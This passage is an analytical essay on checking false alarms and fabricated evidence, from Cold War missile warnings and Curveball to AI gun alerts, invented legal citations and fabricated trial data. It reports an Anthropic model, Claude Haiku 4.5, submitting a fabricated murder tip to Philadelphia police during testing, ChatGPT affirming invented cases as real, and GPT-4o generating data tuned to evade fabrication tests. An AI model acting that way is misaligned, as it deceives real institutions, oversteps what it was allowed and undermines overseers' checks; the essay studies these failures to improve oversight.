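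In March 1980, real missiles set off an alarm. The Soviet Union had launched them in training, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The missiles had not yet landed when the alarm began, and the officers had just enough time to wait until they did.

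### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. Kimball writes that the rocket looked like the start of an American nuclear attack, and that President Boris Yeltsin said it had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system.

Petrov's argument about numbers would have been little help here. An attacker would not try to destroy Russia with a single missile, but might start with one whose warhead would explode high up and blind the radars before the main attack. The rocket's path was better evidence, because within minutes it showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

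Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. If it had, they could have compared the contact with a known, harmless event.

### The radar contact before Pearl Harbor

People can also mistake signs of a real attack for a harmless event they already know about. Shortly after 7 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two Army privates at a radar station on the north coast of Oahu, in Hawaii, saw a very large group of aircraft approaching, more than 130 miles away. They telephoned the information centre, where the officer on duty was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had worked there only once before.

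Tyler knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning. On his way in, he had heard a local radio station playing music overnight, as it did to help such flights find the islands. The contact roughly matched the bombers' expected direction and arrival time, so he told the privates not to worry about it. The aircraft were the first wave of the Japanese attack, which reached Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

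Tyler had made a plausibility check of a kind. He asked what else could produce the contact, and had independent evidence for his answer. The contact's direction and timing fitted a B-17 flight and an attack about equally well, but its size could have distinguished them. The Japanese had sent more than 180 aircraft, far more than the B-17 flight, and the privates had never seen so large a formation on their radar. By most accounts nobody told Tyler how large the contact was, and he did not ask.

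There had been another warning more than an hour before the bombs fell, when the destroyer USS Ward reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Senior officers had received false submarine reports before, so they waited for confirmation. Waiting was reasonable given the low base rate, but it used up the time in which the report would have been useful.

### Israel's fixed idea in 1973

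Israeli military intelligence had more time than Tyler and far more information. By 1973 its judgment of Egypt rested on what Israelis later called "the concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This belief came partly from an excellent source close to the Egyptian leadership, and it had described Egyptian thinking accurately.

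In late 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat decided on a smaller war. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. This plan did not require long-range bombers, so Egypt could attack without showing the sign that Israeli analysts were waiting for.

In the autumn of 1973 Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts accepted its explanation that this was an exercise. A junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, argued in writing that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the papers up. Even when the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, the head of military intelligence still thought war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, hours after a source convinced Israel's leaders that war was coming.

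A fixed idea can keep good evidence from changing an analyst's conclusion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the evacuation of the families was 30 times as likely if war was coming as if it was not. An analyst who began with a 5% chance of war should then put it at about 61%. An analyst who began with 1 in 1,000, out of faith in the concept, would reach only about 3%. Both would have applied Bayes' rule correctly. The second analyst's mistake was in the starting figure, which depended on an assumption about Egypt's aims that nobody had rechecked.

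Petrov's five-missile argument has the same form as the Israelis' concept. He and the Israelis each looked for something they thought a real attack must involve, did not find it, and concluded that there was no attack. Whether this reasoning gave the right answer, as it did only for Petrov, depended on whether the enemy's plans matched the overseer's idea of them.

Earlier false alarms made the Israeli error easier to make. In May 1973 Israel had raised its readiness at considerable cost, and no war came. Military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, and being right gave it more authority in October. In June 1980 Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An attacker who could send false data might use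 it to teach officers to distrust their screens.

### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches the images from about 9,500 cameras for guns. The Baltimore Banner reports that the system has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Trained safety staff are supposed to look at each image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it.

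On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged a student sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of Doritos. The Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
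| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The check took about two minutes and gave the right answer. Police still drew their guns on the student, because the principal did not know the alarm had been cancelled.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found, according to the Banner, that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the later text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and hearing that police had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert. The investigators recommended reviewing that number and having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. School officials said they had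 trained administrators before switching the system on, but the investigators could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records.

The Inspector General also found that the student's hand movement, not the bag, had set off the alert. A company spokesperson had attributed it to lighting on the bag. The investigators found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers a moving object and not a person's race. That argument is weak because a detector can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input. Comparing its false alarm rates across racial groups would show whether it does. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part.

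Four students sued in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their allegations. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), their complaint alleges that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. It also alleges that an officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," after the search found no weapon. The defendants include the school system, the police department and Omnilert's maker. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the claim that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The Inspector General's account supports part of this claim, since it describes poor training and a confusing way of sending messages. But the schools did have a procedure for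 catching false alerts, and the reviewers followed it.

The officers also set out without the information they needed to judge the alarm. An Omnilert alert on its own has less than a 1% chance of needing the police, but the officers received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like something a witness saw. The principal, the school's officer and the precinct had all passed on one camera's mistake without adding any evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns analysts about this kind of circular reporting in its primer. If dispatchers had been required to say that the report came from a camera, and whether a reviewer had confirmed it, the officers could have approached differently.

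As in June 1980, the people with the best evidence had correctly concluded that the alarm was false while others were still acting on it. A cancellation should therefore go to everyone who received the alert and appear on the image itself, so that anyone who opens the image sees the cancellation.

### Driving patterns and face matches

Police act on other AI alerts that are harder to check. The opinion article *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that scans licence-plate camera records and flags cars whose movements look suspicious. In September 2025, an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged.

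The school's reviewers could look at a picture and see whether it showed a gun, but an officer can't tell from a driving pattern whether the driver is a smuggler. You would expect a long, unusual route from a smuggler, but also from someone on holiday, so it hardly distinguishes between them. The officer would need another sign, one that holidaymakers seldom show.

In another case, an immigration officer testified that a raid had followed a lead from ELITE, a program that scores how likely a person is to be at an address. He said he did not know what data its recommendations were based on. On NATO's scale for grading sources, he would have had to give ELITE an F, because he could not judge its reliability.

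Police can check a face recognition match by asking whether the matched person was in the right city that day, though they do not always do so. This is much more informative than comparing the two faces. Software that searches millions of photographs will usually find somebody who looks like the suspect, even if the culprit is not among them, so an officer who sees a resemblance has learned very little. Laperruque counts at least three people in the past year whose wrong matches led to months in jail.

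Laperruque also cites Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, who said immigration officials had told him that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if a face-matching app identifies the person as an alien. If that is the policy, it lets officers disregard evidence that could expose a false match. But Laperruque is arguing against these systems, and he does not say how many alerts led police to a real offender.

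### The cases nobody counts

We can't tell from the well-known cases how often checks succeed, because people remember missile warnings mainly when somebody stopped a false alarm, and police alerts mainly when nobody did. False alarms that are dismissed without an alert are especially easy to miss. On 28 May 1980, six days before the better-known alarm, the same faulty equipment showed 2,020 missiles at SAC and 9,000 at the reserve centre for about six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the public did not learn of this incident for decades. NORAD guessed that its equipment produced such errors two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of them before June 1980.

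Even complete records of false alarms would show only how often officers mistake them for attacks, not how often they would miss a real one. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater covered, no real attack occurred, and officers evaluated 147 possible threats to North America without ever wrongly concluding that an attack was under way. If the cases were independent, we can be 95% confident that the officers' underlying rate of accepting false alarms was below about 2%, which still allows two such mistakes a year.

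The records of Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war have the opposite gap. Historians study those warnings because attacks followed. Tyler's rule of thumb may have been right nearly every time, but historians have no list of the times an officer dismissed a radar contact for equally weak reasons and the aircraft turned out to be friendly.

Famous stories also change as people retell them. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that a caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to June 1980. The hour matches the June alarm, but both accounts blame a simulated attack, which was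 the cause of the November alarm.

The officials who explained these events also had a stake in the lessons people drew from them. According to Brzezinski's summary for Carter, Brown concluded that the November alarm had vindicated the system. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in the Archive's summary, that the same error could have ended much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Wright likewise thinks that officers were sceptical partly because relations were fairly calm. Nobody knows what the same officers would have done with the same screens if relations had been tenser, or how Petrov would have judged a real attack that began with five missiles.

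Organisations can learn something about missed attacks by running realistic simulations without telling the overseers which alarms are real, but organisations need to keep the simulations well away from the live system. NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test centre for that reason after November 1979.

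## Case reports of fabricated evidence

The Iraqi informant known as Curveball deceived American intelligence on purpose, whereas nobody meant the false missile data of 1979 to deceive the officers who saw it. American intelligence believed Curveball for years, although it had long-established methods for testing informants.

### How Curveball's story passed

Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on lorry-mounted laboratories where Iraq made germs for weapons. The BND questioned him at length and passed his account to Washington. According to Arab News, citing the Washington Post, he was the source of more than 100 intelligence reports and the only informant who claimed to have worked in such a laboratory.

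In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, both main official American inquiries traced the claim that they existed chiefly to al-Janabi, known as Curveball. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 al-Janabi told the Guardian that he had made them up.

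CIA weapons analysts studied the chemical engineer's technical descriptions and thought they were too detailed to be invented. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* cites a cryptic reference in one of the official inquiries to American contractors who did a "replication" of the design and found that "it works". But these checks showed at most that such a laboratory could exist, not that Iraq had one, because a chemical engineer making up a laboratory would probably describe one that works.

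Independent checks contradicted Curveball's account. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said lorries used at one site. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis had built the wall to mislead them, so they took evidence against his story as a sign of concealment. His former boss also denied the story when German and British officers asked him about it. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that UN inspectors gathered evidence disproving the account shortly before the war, but that the White House ignored it.

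Powell told the Security Council that he had other sources, one of whom was a former Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had not attached that warning to the major's earlier reports, so analysts kept using them. Much as at Kenwood High School, someone had made the right check, but the people who needed the result did not have it.

### Warnings that stopped nothing

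The Americans' most obvious check was to question Curveball themselves, but the BND refused. His German handler, who resented American intelligence, had told his superiors that Curveball was anti-American and would not talk. The CIA first interviewed Curveball a year after the invasion, and the American officers who met him thought he was obviously a fabricator.

In the autumn of 2002, the CIA's head of European operations, Tyler Drumheller, again pressed a German counterpart for access to Curveball. The official refused but warned that Curveball might be making things up. Accounts disagree about how clear the German position was. Vickrey writes in *German Intel Warned US on WMD Source* that the BND gave the CIA numerous warnings and cited Curveball's mental instability. According to another account, the BND played down his importance but never admitted that he wasn't credible, and it kept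 paying him until 2008. Drumheller also had to consider whether the German doubts were politically motivated, because Germany's government opposed the war.

The warnings did move up the CIA. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* summarises what officers told one of the inquiries. One said they warned John McLaughlin, the deputy director, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin replied that he hoped it wasn't true. Another said they warned the director, George Tenet, by telephone at about midnight before Powell's speech, and was told that Tenet was exhausted. McLaughlin and Tenet said they did not remember these warnings. In a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, McLaughlin wrote that he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known, and that he and Powell's staff had spent much of their time cutting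 claims they thought unreliable.

Everyone involved was speaking after the failure, so it is hard to know whose memory to trust. But the account of James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, is interesting even if everyone was honest. He said he knew of problems with handling Curveball, but not that Curveball was the main source for the assessments of Iraq's biological weapons. Analysts who knew how much depended on Curveball had never met him. Step 6 of ACH, which is to identify the few items a conclusion depends on, would have been useful here if somebody had shown the result to the people who handled the source.

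The CIA also discouraged doubt, which a written technique can do little to prevent. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials punished in-house critics who had proof that Curveball had lied, and that the agency did not admit the error until May 2004.

### Why a detailed, expected story is hard to catch

The analysts believed that a liar could not supply so much detail, which may be true of most liars. Suppose that only one in 20 people who invent a story about secret weapons knows enough engineering to make it technically sound. Detail then looks like excellent evidence of honesty, but interviewers soon drop the 19 whose stories make no sense, so the analysts in another country see only the twentieth person's reports. Detail no longer helps them tell liars from honest informants, because every informant whose reports reach them has supplied it.

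The story also matched what analysts already suspected. In the 1990s, UN inspectors had wondered whether Iraq was using mobile laboratories, which would explain why they could not find a factory. One theory is that this suspicion spread from the inspectors to Iraqi exiles and came back to Western intelligence as an informant's report. Nobody has shown that it reached Curveball this way. If it did, the match between his story and the analysts' expectations was no evidence that the story was true.

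Karvetski and Mandel use Curveball as their example of what happens when analysts judge a source badly, and the technique they tested did not help people weigh doubtful sources. Still, an overseer can disprove a detailed fabrication more easily than a vague one. Curveball named a specific place, and a wall there contradicted his account.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote to the Philadelphia police offering information about an unsolved murder. The message contained a fabricated account of "seeing someone matching the description" near the street in question and a request for the police to get in touch.

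Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four categories of unwanted behaviour. The company had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's view that the model was apparently producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The motive part of the deception checklist would therefore have found nothing.

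A careful reader could have noticed two oddities. The police page gave no description of the killer for anyone to match, and the writer asked for a reply but left the name and contact fields empty. Neither is strong evidence that the tip was invented, because a real witness might have read a description in a newspaper, and frightened witnesses often leave out their names. The tip gave no time, face, car or clothing that a detective could compare with the case file.

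The false tip was marked as spam, so no detective had to judge it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), officials did not explain why it was marked, so the filter deserves little credit as a check for fabrication. If it reacted to the empty contact fields, it may also be discarding real anonymous tips, which a murder inquiry can badly need.

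Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October by most accounts, though a note in the company's report gives 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the website's records only after Anthropic told them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

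Each side had half of the information it needed. The police had the tip but could not know that a machine had written it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that neither knew the tip existed until Anthropic found it in the logs, although the log had shown what the model did from the first night. Logging an AI agent's every action does little to prevent harm if nobody reads the log for ten weeks.

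Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in its report. It already knew about those cases, so the tests give little evidence that the tools would block new ones. The company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It judged that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders can't check how many it has missed. The model had no control over the logs, but Anthropic did. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, told TechCrunch that the disclosure was encouraging but showed the need for independent verification.

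### The officer who became a frog

Some fabrications are obvious without an investigation. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that drafts reports from body camera recordings. During one call, Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television in the background. The recording picked up the film's soundtrack, and the software drafted a report in which the officer turned into a frog.

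SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) calls the frog error the safest the technology can make, because no sergeant would approve it. It contrasts this with a report in which a suspect reaches "into" his waistband when he actually reached "toward" it. The sentence reads normally, but the wrong word could help justify a shooting.

SmarterArticles describes a 2026 study in which the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues gave 92 reviewers 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with help from an AI system. The reviewers were all sergeants or higher ranks with long experience of approving reports. Without knowing which reports were AI-assisted, they rated those reports less accurate than the others, by about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 36th. When asked to identify the AI-assisted reports, they did no better than a coin flip.

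The lower ratings suggest that the reviewers noticed something, but a sergeant with only a vague sense that a report is poor doesn't know which word to correct. Someone has to watch the video to learn whether the suspect reached toward his waistband or into it.

A camera can't record some details, such as the smell of alcohol on a driver's breath. If the software adds such a detail, only the officer can say whether it is true, and an officer who reads the draft first may come to remember it that way. It would be safer for officers to note what the camera missed before they see the draft. Keeping the original draft would also let a court see what the officer changed. Several departments in Wyoming are testing such software, but the state has no law that specifically requires them to keep the draft.

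### Invented court cases

A made-up legal citation has none of the frog's absurdity, so the only dependable check is to look it up.

The best-known example shows why asking an AI to confirm its own output is not a reliable check. In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca, and the results included several cases that did not exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, the reply was that it was and that it could be found in the standard legal databases. The court demanded copies of the decisions, and he and a colleague submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. The fabrication was confirmed when the judge contacted the court that had supposedly decided one of the cases, which had no such case and had assigned the docket number to a different one.

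The lawyer had checked and had even obtained documents, but all of his evidence came from the system that had invented the cases, rather than from an independent source such as the court's own register.

This check works even when no one knows who or what made the mistake. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but denied using AI to write that section. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not decide where the citations had come from. It removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

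A real case found in the register may still not support the point. Newsroom America gives the example of a database of AI failures that listed *State v. Smith* as an incident. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI as the system at fault. The database's published method includes a model-based check that has to produce an exact quotation from the source. This check can catch an invented passage, but someone still has to read the quoted passage to judge whether it supports the claim.

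### A trial with no patients

Scientific data can be tested in more ways than a citation can, because real measurements have patterns that are tedious to imitate. In 2023 the Italian eye surgeon Andrea Taloni and two colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to invent clinical trial data showing that one form of corneal transplant was better than another. A real trial with 77 participants had found the two about equally good for up to two years. GPT-4 produced a table of hundreds of patients showing the result they had asked for.

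The journal *Nature* then asked two research-integrity specialists at the University of Manchester, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the table. They found several signs that nobody had collected the data.

| What they compared | What real data would probably show | What the invented data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' names and recorded sex | A match in most cases | Many mismatches |
| Eye measurements before and after surgery | Some link, since the same eye is measured twice | No link |
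| Last digits of patients' ages | All ten digits about equally common | Too many ages ending in 7 or 8 |

In the digit test, about 60 of 300 patients should have ages ending in 7 or 8, and the count would usually fall between 46 and 74. A count of 90 would be very hard to explain by chance alone. But the expected pattern depends on how people record the data. Nurses who read blood pressure from a dial tend to round to the nearest 0 or 5, so uneven last digits are normal in those readings.

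An examiner who runs many such tests will also find oddities in honest data. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags 5% of genuine datasets, 64% of genuine datasets would fail at least one. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, but it is rarely enough to justify an accusation.

Examiners also need individual patients' data, not just the averages that papers print. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported in 2021 that he had found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had a full spreadsheet and in 2% of the rest. The gap overstates how much the spreadsheets helped, because he had requested some of them when he was already suspicious. He also judged the data false himself, mostly without a confession. Even so, many of the fabrications he identified would not have been visible in a table of averages.

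### An explosion nobody else saw

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes. Nick Waters, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, pointed out faults in the image, such as a fence that merged into the crowd barriers. He also noted that nobody else had posted a picture, a video or a first-hand account. The local fire department soon said there had been no explosion.

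The absence of other witnesses was better evidence of fabrication than the mistakes Waters spotted in the image, and it remains useful now that image generators no longer make most of those mistakes. Thousands of commuters with phones are around the Pentagon on a weekday morning, so a real explosion there must produce other pictures. Without them, the claim of an explosion fails a hoop test.

As with Petrov's radars, the test needs time to work. Thirty seconds after a real explosion there might be only one picture, but after 20 minutes, having only one would be very hard to explain. The location also matters, because an explosion on a remote hillside at night could easily have one witness or none.

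A determined forger can also fake more witnesses by generating the same scene from several angles and posting it from several accounts. The overseer then needs confirmation from a source the forger could not have created, such as a fire department, a traffic camera or a reporter already at the scene.

### Software faults that nobody can reproduce

People can check a report of a software fault by running the program. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data in billions of devices, have often had to do this. In May 2025 they received an elaborate report of a security flaw that included what looked like output from a debugging tool, but the crash it described was in a function that did not exist.

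Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote that fewer than one in 20 of the security reports it received in 2025 were real. He blamed AI for much of the decline in the share of real reports, and the project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. If a volunteer needs two hours to test each report and one in 20 is real, the project spends 38 hours on false reports for every flaw it finds, while a model can write a false report in a minute.

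In September 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the curl project a long list of suspected faults he had found with AI tools, and it led to dozens of genuine corrections. Rejecting every report that reads as if AI wrote it would be quicker, but it would be a mistake, because a report's style is little help in judging whether to believe it.

The maintainers can instead ask for a short program that triggers the fault. They must run it on their own machine, because a model can fabricate test output as easily as the report. This moves most of the work to the person making the claim. The test would wrongly dismiss some real flaws, particularly those that appear only when two operations happen to run at the same time, so a maintainer should still read the code when the possible damage is serious.

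### When publishing the signs helps the forger

A list of the signs of fabrication can also be used to make fabricated data harder to detect. Taloni and a larger group tested this in a second study, published in 2025. They had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, invent 12 datasets for three imaginary eye trials, and examined them for signs of fabrication. They then wrote those signs into the instructions for a customised version of the model and had it make 12 more datasets. The second batch avoided many of the signs found in the first. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so passing the old tests is probably weaker evidence now that data are genuine.

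Publishing a test for fabrication helps forgers most when the test checks material they supply themselves. Once someone has explained the test, a forger can easily match names to sexes or even out last digits. In terms of Bayes' rule, the sign of authenticity becomes nearly as likely in a forgery as in genuine data. Publication helps much less when the test relies on someone else's records. A forger may know that an inspector will compare a trial's data with the hospital's patient files, but still has to get false patients into those files.

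Published lists of tests are still useful, because careless forgers will keep failing the old tests and honest people need to know what a reviewer will ask them to keep. But it is dangerous to treat a pass as evidence of honesty once the test is well known. Keeping a list secret works only until someone leaks it or works it out from which forgeries get caught.

Detectives use a different kind of secrecy, holding back a few facts about each crime so that a tip or confession that includes one of them is close to conclusive evidence. If the Philadelphia police had received a tip with a held-back detail, they would have had good reason to act on it. Claude's tip contained no such detail, since the model had only the information on the page.

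The method depends on the facts staying secret, but detectives can reveal them through their questions. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied 40 people who confessed to crimes and were later cleared by DNA evidence. All but two of their confessions contained specific details that an innocent person should not have known, and the police had probably supplied many of those details unintentionally. A full recording of the interview lets somebody else check who mentioned a detail first. It also makes sense to keep such details out of questions to a language model, which will readily build its answer around whatever the question contains. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent ran a test should ask how many failures there were, not whether there were three.
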